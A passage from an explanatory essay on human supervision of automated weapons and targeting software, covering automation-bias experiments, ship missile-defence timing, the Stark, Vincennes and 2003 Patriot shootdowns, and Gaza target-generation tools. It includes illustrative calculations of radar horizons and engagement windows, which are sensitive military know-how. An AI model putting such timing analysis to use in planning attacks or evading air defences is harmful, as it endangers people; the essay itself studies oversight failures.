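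People may also defer to a machine because doing so lets them feel less responsible if the result is terrible. Dobos and colleagues describe this as "moral buffering", an idea they take from Mary Cummings, an engineer who has studied automation in military decisions. More time would not remove this motive, and might give an operator longer to find reasons for agreeing with the machine.

### When extra time helps

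Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over their final answer, and they still followed a robot whose advice was random. The evidence-collection model explains why the extra time didn't prevent this. The images had gone, so further thought produced no new information. A longer delay before a strike will likewise give no new information to a supervisor who is looking at a frozen picture or a coloured box labelled "hostile".

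Time was more useful in an experiment where people could use it to investigate. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 126 people to find the hostile ship among six on a simplified radar screen. Participants moved their own ship and watched how the others responded. The hostile ship either approached theirs or copied its movements, but about a quarter of all ships' moves were random, so a single move was weak evidence of intent. Participants could make between 5 and 35 moves before answering, and those who made more moves tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.47).

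This result gives some support to tactical patience, which Stewart and Hinds argued for using doctrine and examples. Time helps when it brings in new observations. The result is not proof, since careful people may both move more and do better for other reasons.

The experiment also tested a software aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship. With it, people made about 16 moves instead of 20 and answered correctly 75% of the time instead of about half. But the aid alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it. They sometimes overruled it when it was right, and they followed it in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong.

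That is a serious objection to relying on supervision to prevent mistakes, because a person who is less accurate than the machine can make the result worse by intervening. The objection is weaker when the person has information that the machine lacks, such as that a convoy of refugees is using the road. In Patton's task, the person and the aid worked from the same ship movements.

Time pressure also affects how much people rely on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people assessed pathology images with AI help. Under time pressure, they relied more heavily on the AI and its mistakes harmed their performance more, but automation bias did not become more frequent. Removing the pressure might therefore reduce the harm without reducing how often people accept the AI's mistakes.

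### Training and better displays

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest this may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often. The cadets gave more weight to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still being tested.

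Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign people to train at West Point, though, and the academy selects its students. The cadets also did better on the practice task, getting 77% correct against the public's 52%, although the difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for this. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. Training is still a plausible explanation for the difference in automation bias, but the comparison cannot confirm it.

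Research on police officers suggests what useful training might teach. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that accurate decisions were associated with looking in the right place. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their glances directed at the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. In the model's terms, such officers collect stronger evidence per second, which improves accuracy without more time. Someone supervising a weapon can do the same only if the display shows the relevant feature.

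Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced algorithm aversion and led people to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. In Patton's, half of the participants saw a reason for each alert, such as the number of recent moves in which a ship had shadowed theirs. These participants trusted the aid more but were no more accurate. They followed it in 74% of the trials in which it was wrong, compared with 68% for those without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the first explanation also took time, which a supervisor with only a few seconds may not have.

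It may work better to prompt users to verify the machine's output independently. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs that do this work best against automation bias. One way is to ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. That is not enough on its own, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and then deferred to the machine.

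There is less evidence that a forced delay helps. Patton and colleagues made all participants complete five moves before they could answer, and withheld the aid until the sixth so that people would gather some evidence themselves. Because everyone had to wait, the experiment cannot show whether waiting improved their decisions. If a designer adds a delay, the results on extra time suggest giving people something to look at during it, such as a second camera angle.

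### From cadets to trained crews

None of these experiments tested a qualified crew operating its own weapon in combat. Practice should make real crews faster and more accurate than civilians on a laptop, and the Air Force planners' poor performance on unfamiliar problems suggests that familiarity matters a lot. But fear, fatigue and hours of watching an uneventful screen could make crews perform worse, and experiments lasting less than an hour hardly capture these effects.

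The machines in the experiments also made mistakes far more often than armed forces would tolerate. Holbrook's robot was no better than chance. A fielded system may be right hundreds of times in a row, and people stop checking when that happens. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The low rates among the cadets may therefore be too optimistic for a crew whose system almost never fails. Trained soldiers have also trusted a system's mistaken classification in war, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

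Rules and orders can also outweigh individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the result can be bad even if no operator is biased. An experiment that tests people one at a time cannot detect this.

The percentages should therefore not go into a weapon's specification. The general pattern, that people with less time gather less evidence and make more mistakes, is more likely to carry over because it appears in tasks as different as luggage screening and shooting decisions. Finding out how much time a particular crew needs requires testing that crew with its own equipment and realistic errors.

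### One person and many machines

Robotics researchers use two quantities to estimate how many machines one supervisor can handle. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor must spend on it when it needs attention.

Number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of an operator's time. While one drone flies unattended, she can deal with 60 / 20 = 3 others, so she can handle four in all. Some reports, since disputed, described target checks in Gaza that also took 20 seconds.

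Four is an upper limit, because four drones at 20 seconds each fill the whole 80-second cycle and leave her no time to think about the wider situation. The formula also assumes that the drones need her one after another. If all four find a target at once and each strike is 30 seconds away, she can finish with the first drone after 20 seconds but with the second only after 40, so three of the four strikes would go ahead without a completed check.

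One person could not properly supervise a swarm of 40 such drones individually. If she cut the interaction time to about 1.5 seconds, she would have too little time to judge, since people needed almost half that long just to recognise a gun in a single picture already in front of them. If she kept the 20 seconds, each drone would operate unattended for 13 minutes at a time, and her judgement would go out of date.

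The number of supervisors needed grows in proportion to the number of drones. If each person can supervise four, 40 drones need ten people, who must also avoid giving conflicting orders. Decision-support systems likewise need more people to check their output as they propose more targets. Shereshevsky imagines an AI system that produces 50 targets a day, where human analysts might have found 100 in a year. If a proper check takes an hour per target, checking them all takes 50 hours of work every day.

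Armed forces can avoid the limit by having one person control the swarm as a group. She might approve attacks on armoured vehicles in one valley for ten minutes and keep a button that stops every drone. Pressing the button takes no longer for 40 drones than for one, but noticing that one of the 40 has picked the wrong vehicle is much harder. Researchers are still studying far simpler versions of that task. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants had to identify the colour of a drone that had disappeared. A supervisor who cannot follow individual drones has to rely mainly on the restrictions she set before launch.

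## Ship defences against incoming missiles

A warship's radar may detect a missile flying just above the waves only 30 to 90 seconds before it hits. When several arrive together, an officer cannot check and approve each shot in time. Navies took this problem more seriously after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, and they came to rely on defences that can fire by themselves while the crew watches. Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that more than 45 states operate about 2,000 close-in weapon systems, which defend a ship against missiles in the last few kilometres of their approach.

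### From detection to firing

Phalanx, the most common of these weapons, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980. Its search radar scans from the horizon to straight overhead. When the radar picks up a moving object, a computer evaluates whether it is a threat, and a second radar tracks it so that the gun can aim. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9.1 km in automatic mode and engages at about 3.6 km. It then checks whether the target is destroyed, stops firing and turns to the next one. According to the US Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun fires at missiles at a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and has a magazine of 1,550 rounds.

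The crew can also run an air defence system like Phalanx in manual mode, where an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, a single crew member at a monitoring station may be the only person watching, and can do little except stop the gun. Bode and Watts point out that the difference between the modes shrinks as time runs out. An operator who must approve a shot within seconds has little more than a brief chance to refuse it.

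Aegis works on a larger scale, linking the main radar of a cruiser or destroyer to the ship's interceptor missiles. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew programs Aegis with "doctrine statements", if-then rules about what counts as a threat. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's study of these systems, Aegis sorts each object the radar detects by position, altitude, course and speed, and by whether it answers a coded signal as a friendly aircraft would. If the result matches a hostile missile, the system calculates an intercept, selects a weapon and can launch it without further human action.

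In practice, the US Navy interrupts this sequence before the launch. Montgomery explains that the crew writes the pause into the doctrine statements and backs it up with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that can disable the missile launchers. With this pause, Aegis falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which it would otherwise meet.

### How many seconds the crew has

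A ship's radar cannot see past the curve of the Earth, so a low-flying missile stays hidden until it is fairly close. The distance to the radar horizon is roughly:

Distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height in m + √missile height in m)

With the antenna 20 m above the sea and the missile 5 m above it, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 m per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 m per second, it takes 31 seconds. The heights and speeds are illustrative, as are the times calculated from them, including those for Phalanx.

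| Point on the missile's path | Distance from ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the radar horizon | 28 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| Phalanx ranks its threats | 9.1 km | 30 s | 10 s |
| Phalanx engages | 3.6 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Maximum effective range of the gun | 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |

The gun has to start firing before the missile comes within the gun's effective range, because the rounds take more than a second to travel 1.5 km. There are 18 seconds between ranking the threats and engaging the slower missile, and 6 seconds for the faster one. An operator could perhaps stop a mistaken engagement in 18 seconds, but 6 seconds is less time than Kahn and colleagues gave people to identify an aircraft from its shape.

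Long-range interceptors require an even earlier decision. An interceptor that averages 900 metres per second needs 11 seconds to reach a point 10 km from the ship. The slower missile reaches that point 59 seconds after crossing the horizon and the faster one after 20, so the crew has about 48 seconds to detect the slower missile, decide and launch, and about 8 seconds for the faster one.

An officer has even less time for each missile when several arrive at once. If four arrive together and one officer approves the shots in turn, the officer has 12 seconds for each missile at the lower speed and 2 seconds at the higher.

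The gun also runs short of time. If it needs four seconds per missile, it can engage three of the slower missiles in the 12 seconds before impact, but only one of the faster ones. Its full magazine allows about 21 seconds of firing. Removing the person from the sequence therefore improves the ship's chances of survival but does not guarantee it.

### Decisions made before the attack

Since the crew cannot judge each missile, it has to make the important decisions earlier. It chooses the mode, the sectors of sky to concentrate on, the features that mark an object as a threat, and when to switch on the automatic mode.

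Much of this goes into the doctrine statements. Before a deployment, an Aegis crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet and writes rules for them. Montgomery says the crew should update the rules when the ship moves to another region. A rule that is safe in mid-ocean could be dangerous under an airline route. Operators of air defences may also set engagement zones based on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft.

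Combat-systems operators whom Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons for keeping a person involved before a launch. They regard the use of lethal force as the commanding officer's decision, and they do not fully trust Aegis, partly because they are not always sure how the doctrine statements will interact. Atmospheric conditions and a cluttered coastline can also make a radar show false objects or miss real ones.

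Montgomery argues that this pause is becoming too dangerous. She opens with an invented attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for permission to fire, and missiles flying at three times the speed of sound arrive less than five seconds after the call to battle stations. An invented scenario cannot show how likely such an attack is, but faster missiles do leave crews less time to decide. Montgomery explains that the Navy accepts this risk because, in peacetime, an accidental launch could look to China like an attack, so a setting that protects the crew during a war could also start one.

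### USS Stark, 1987

Two American crews in the Persian Gulf had minutes to decide and still failed, one by waiting and the other by firing.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter flew down the Gulf towards the frigate USS Stark. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, knew about the aircraft by 8.05 p.m., when it was about 200 nautical miles away. The ship's own radar picked it up at 70 miles at 8.58. *USS Stark, On Fire* recounts that the fighter locked its fire-control radar onto the frigate four minutes later. A reconstruction on a commercial aviation site, MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, puts the first missile launch at 9.07, from 22.5 miles, and the second about a minute later. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

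The Stark's Phalanx gun was in manual mode. Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept it there because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said he had no time to switch modes. Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that the gun should have alerted the crew even in manual mode, and that investigators suspected a fault. But they knew of no evidence that the gun would have been unable to fire if the crew had switched it to automatic in time.

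The crew also failed to turn the ship so that the gun could fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, which reported that the Navy had reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer. MiGFlug says that a lookout saw the first launch but reported it as a surface contact, and that a later report of an incoming missile never reached the officer directing the ship's weapons. MiGFlug places the radio challenge after the first launch, but the U.S. Navy says that the pilot ignored two queries before he fired.

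At 300 metres per second, a missile takes about two minutes to cover 22.5 miles. That should be long enough to switch a gun to automatic, but nobody with the authority to do so realised soon enough that an attack had begun. Brindel had sensible reasons for using manual mode, since the United States was not at war with Iraq and other aircraft were flying nearby. But in that mode the gun could protect the ship only if someone noticed the danger and acted.

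### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data on the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports the official finding that the airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, while the crew believed it was descending at a fighter's speed to attack. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away.

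Part of the confusion came from a change in the aircraft's track number. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, and the crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true, but the computer had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet and now listed the airliner as 4131. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that after the attack Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, at first wrongly told the public that the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor.

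The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing and giving off no fighter radar signals. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that its better radar gave Rogers better information.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy defense secretary, blames the shootdown on cognitive overload among commanders who were dealing with gunboats and a supposed air attack at the same time. He suggests that software that combined the data better might have prevented it. That is plausible, since a clear display of the airliner's altitude would have contradicted what Rogers had heard. The shootdown is a weaker argument for automatic firing, because the outcome would have depended on the doctrine statement. Aegis would not have fired if the statement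 had required a fast, descending target, but it would have if the statement had covered any unidentified aircraft that came close and ignored radio warnings.

Extra time would have helped Rogers only if he had used it to check the altitude or to ask Sides. The airliner was approaching at 360 knots and would have covered nine miles in about a minute and a half, so he could not have waited long. The punishment of the Stark's officers had also given captains in the Gulf a reason to fire early, although it is hard to know whether this affected Rogers.

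### Why the ICRC is less worried about ships

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, told AFP in November, during talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, that soldiers supervise ship defence systems but do not approve each strike (*Robots tueurs*, 2026). He considers the risks to civilians limited when these systems are used on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures.

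The missile's signature is probably the most important part of this judgement, because almost no civilian aircraft flies just above the waves at several hundred metres per second. A missile is also a military objective by nature, so its legal status will not change between activation and firing. The open sea reduces the danger further, because there are few people for a stray round to hit.

Human supervision adds little once a missile is seconds away. It is more useful in the preceding hours, when the crew can see that an airliner or a friendly aircraft is approaching and switch off the automatic mode. For this reason, Work stresses that Aegis can return quickly to human control. US policy also gives weight to supervision by exempting supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

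These conditions are common among the autonomous weapons already in service. The ICRC reports that forces use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and that many are fixed in place. It warns that an enemy may still deceive the sensors. Being at sea does not by itself meet these conditions. Vincennes was under a civilian air route and fired at an aircraft, so Gisel's reasoning would not cover a similar engagement in automatic mode.

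### The same defences on land and against drones

The US Army sent its first two land-based versions of Phalanx to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. A falling shell has a distinctive path and leaves as little time to react as a missile, so the case for automatic firing is similar. But the naval gun fires solid tungsten rounds that can travel more than 5 km, and on land those that miss could come down on a town. According to NavWeaps, the land version uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves, to reduce the risk to civilians and friendly troops. The system also sets off strobe lights to warn people to take cover.

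Self-destructing rounds do not help if the system picks the wrong target. Friendly and civilian aircraft often share the sky over land. Patriot, an American land-based system similar to Aegis, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The range of targets can also widen. Bode and Watts quote the exporter of the AK-630M-2, a Russian naval gun, as advertising it for use against "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore". A gun that automatically selected and fired at people would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban.

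The argument that operators have too little time to decide is weaker for cheap drones. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, again an illustrative figure, needs three minutes to reach the ship from 9.1 km, the range at which Phalanx ranks threats. An operator can use that time to look at the target, which is worthwhile because a small, slow object may be a hobbyist's drone or a bird. The current version has an infrared camera and control stations at which operators can identify a target by sight before firing, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX. An older U.S. Navy fact file describes automatic engagement of missiles but a "man-in-the-loop" for boats, helicopters and small aircraft.

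If 20 drones arrive together, the three minutes give an operator only nine seconds for each, and the crew may have to switch to automatic mode. The crew would then be relying on a target profile much less distinctive than a missile's, and near a port or a city they could no longer count on civilians being absent.

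## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews shot down two friendly jets with Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence system, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. In both shootdowns, the crews were supervising the system and could have held their fire, but they trusted their screens, which showed enemy missiles.

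Patriot's task in the 2003 war was to destroy Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### Two ways to fire

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. The operator can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode.

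*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He considers the mode reasonable for Safeguard but poor for Patriot, which operates in lower, more crowded airspace where objects are easier to mistake for one another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

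Crews used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to direct each engagement. Hawley recounts that close calls with friendly aircraft were reported, but that the Army came away convinced that the system was reliable and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. A specialist who investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told Hawley that he had predicted everything that happened.

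### Three incidents in eleven days

The first shootdown took place in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in Britain. A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British Board of Inquiry's findings, the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot sent an electronic identification request and received no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen. The Ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

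According to the Board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. The figures may cover different intervals, such as the whole time the object was on the screen and the time left once the crew had to act, but neither Hawley nor the Board explains the difference.

The F-16 incident followed on 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to Fox News. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the Patriot on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified the jet as an enemy. The F-16's pilot then fired an anti-radiation missile at what seemed to be an enemy battery, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

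On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre above the battery also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other crews more confident. Two interceptors were fired at the jet, and White was killed. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war.

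| Aircraft | Date (local) | What Patriot reported | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado | 23 March | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | 2 |
| US Air Force F-16 | 24 March | A hostile aircraft | None, as the crew had taken cover | 0 |
| US Navy F/A-18 | 2 April | A ballistic missile | Unclear, with seconds between the two batteries' reports | 1 |

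### Why the screens were wrong

Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crews were poorly placed to notice the problem because they knew little about the data used to set up the system, as the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) acknowledges.

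The F/A-18 shootdown had a different cause. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their signals could interfere and create a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley believes the crew fired at such a track and the interceptor, which searches for its target with its own radar as it gets close, found the jet instead.

The encrypted identification system should have protected the Tornado, but the aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The Ministry of Defence says the battery could also have requested a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted system performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in earlier training exercises.

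The codes were missing and the crew was isolated because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, whether or not the battery fired automatically. The Defense Science Board found that better-equipped batteries could also be "very much alone", because American air defence systems did not share and match their data reliably.

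Many of these faults were years old, and none arose from the pace of the decision. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that they stem from how the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed the software. The Army and Raytheon brought in soldiers' experience mainly during final testing, when major changes were expensive. Ding points out that testers had already seen Patriot misidentify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor warned operators about it in training.

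The pace matters most in training. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised the "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Crews had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles. According to the Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

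A crew that knew how rare real missiles were might have been more suspicious of the system's alarms. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Even if the software had misclassified only one flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have produced about nine false alarms, so about half of its alarms would have been false.

### Would more time have saved them?

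A delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The Board found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The symbol on the screen would then have changed without the crew having to work anything out. This is the best evidence for a slower pace, although it depends on the Tornado making a movement that an anti-radiation missile would not.

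It is much less clear that waiting would have saved White. In the first extra seconds, a second battery reported the same false track, which made everyone surer of it. The extra observations in Patton and colleagues' radar experiment came from the ships' actual behaviour, whereas two radars that interfere with each other can both report the same error. Waiting longer would have helped only if the false track had disappeared or someone had checked it against a different source, such as the Navy's record of where its jets were.

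An operator could also have aborted the interceptors after launch. The Army board thought the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. If that finding is right, stricter compliance would not have prevented the shootdown.

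No delay would have helped in the F-16 incident, because nobody was watching the screen.

### What the armed forces changed

Commanders made the first change within days of the Tornado's loss. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

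This safeguard failed on 2 April. When the false missile appeared, the tactical director told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch, which seems to contradict Hawley's account. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's report that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is consistent with an order to get ready.

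The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders also barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted identification code. Patriot crews fired no more missiles in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so it is unknown whether permission would have arrived in time. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

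The British Board and the commander who reviewed its work recommended closer coordination of airspace, an identification check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft, and for new software, displays and training to give operators more control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that by December 2004 the Army had added satellite radio links at battalion level and improved the classification software.

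The evidence on whether these reforms worked is discouraging. The Army later tested new software with a larger command team, because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone. Hawley, whose laboratory took part, reports that friendly-fire shootdowns like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Training now includes such cases, and instructors teach crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that training was still too short, that soldiers changed jobs before they became proficient, and that the same mistakes recurred when tests departed from the script.

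There is little evidence from combat either way. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 but does not name the weapon involved.

### The missiles were real

Defenders of the crews can point out that Patriot hit all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged, according to the Army. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. One of the missiles came within seconds of reaching the headquarters of the coalition's ground forces in Kuwait. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and 28 American soldiers died. A rule that made crews wait before firing could have led to similar losses in 2003.

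Patriot crews still have very little time to act. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, described a crew waiting for an Iranian attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar, knowing it would have about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail". The War Zone, which reported his account, adds that the battery would have been among Iran's first targets. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that crews need a high level of automation when many ballistic missiles arrive together.

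This is a strong argument for firing quickly at ballistic missiles, but a weaker one for anything that resembles an anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually launch anti-radiation missiles, and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, although a crew in the first days of the war could not be sure it would. Theodore Postol, a physicist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, went further and argued that with no enemy planes flying, there was never a reason to fire at an aircraft. But neither crew thought it was firing at an aircraft, so a ban on doing so would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18.

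### When the operator does nothing

The better default for when an operator does nothing depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on how many people would die in each case. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, M the expected deaths if a real missile gets through, and A the deaths if the battery shoots down an innocent aircraft. Assuming that the interceptor always hits, firing costs fewer lives on average when:

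p > A / (A + M)

For a jet with two people aboard and a missile that would kill 28, as one did at Dhahran, the threshold is 2/30, or about 7%. Most missiles kill far fewer people. If they kill one person on average, the threshold rises to 67%. For an airliner carrying 290 people, like the one USS Vincennes shot down, the threshold is 91% even if the missile would kill 28.

Nine of the ten American engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003 were against real ones. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was against the Tornado. These are too few cases to base a policy on, but they suggest different defaults for the two threats, with automatic fire reserved for ballistic missiles. Such defaults depend on correct classification, and they would not have protected White, because his battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the software reported one.

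An operator's silence is also hard to interpret. The operator may agree with the machine, or may be confused, busy or, like the F-16 battery's crew, absent. On 2 April, the tactical director apparently did not realise that the battery would fire without a further order. An extra minute would have made no difference unless the officer had learned in that time that a veto was necessary. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, but the interceptors would not have launched without a further order.

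Requiring approval does not solve the problem if crews approve by habit. The British inquiry describes the launch against the Tornado as the crew's decision, but that crew had learned to trust the classification and fire early. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. Even so, if the weapon holds fire by default, someone has to act before it fires. This gives a sceptical operator a chance to ask a question and prevents the weapon from firing by accident when the operator is absent.

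## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

In the wars in Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets much faster than intelligence officers could find them on their own, but people still approved the strikes. Israel's Habsora and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. In 2019, the ICRC suggested that this kind of software may need to "inform decision-making" at human speed.

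An incoming missile gives a ship's crew a deadline that nobody on board can change. Officers who check a target list mostly work to a deadline that their own commanders chose. The average time they have for each target is:

Time per target = number of reviewers × time each reviewer works / number of targets

If software produces ten times as many targets for the same staff, they have a tenth of the time to review each one. A person still approves every strike but has less time to judge it.

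### Habsora and the supply of targets

Habsora, also known as the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. The Israeli military acknowledged using it on 2 November 2023, a few weeks into its war with Hamas, and said that it helped "to produce targets at a fast pace". Much of the other public information about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation with the news site Local Call that draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The investigation also quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the army's AI-based targeting division produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas in the past the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza.

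Kochavi's comparison exaggerates the change in wartime. In 2014, five years before the army set up the division, it struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days, or more than 100 a day. But intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. In 2023, a senior officer said that the army was finding new targets faster than it attacked them. Software helped to end the shortage of targets that had limited how long the bombing could continue at such a rate.

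In the first five days of the 2023 war, Israel struck 2,687 targets, about 540 a day. Software does not fully explain this pace. Half were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Sources said the army attacked these mainly to put pressure on civilians. The air force said every attack had a legitimate military target.

One source who had worked in the targeting division said, "We work quickly and there is no time to delve deep into the target." He added that the staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

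### Lavender and the 20-second check

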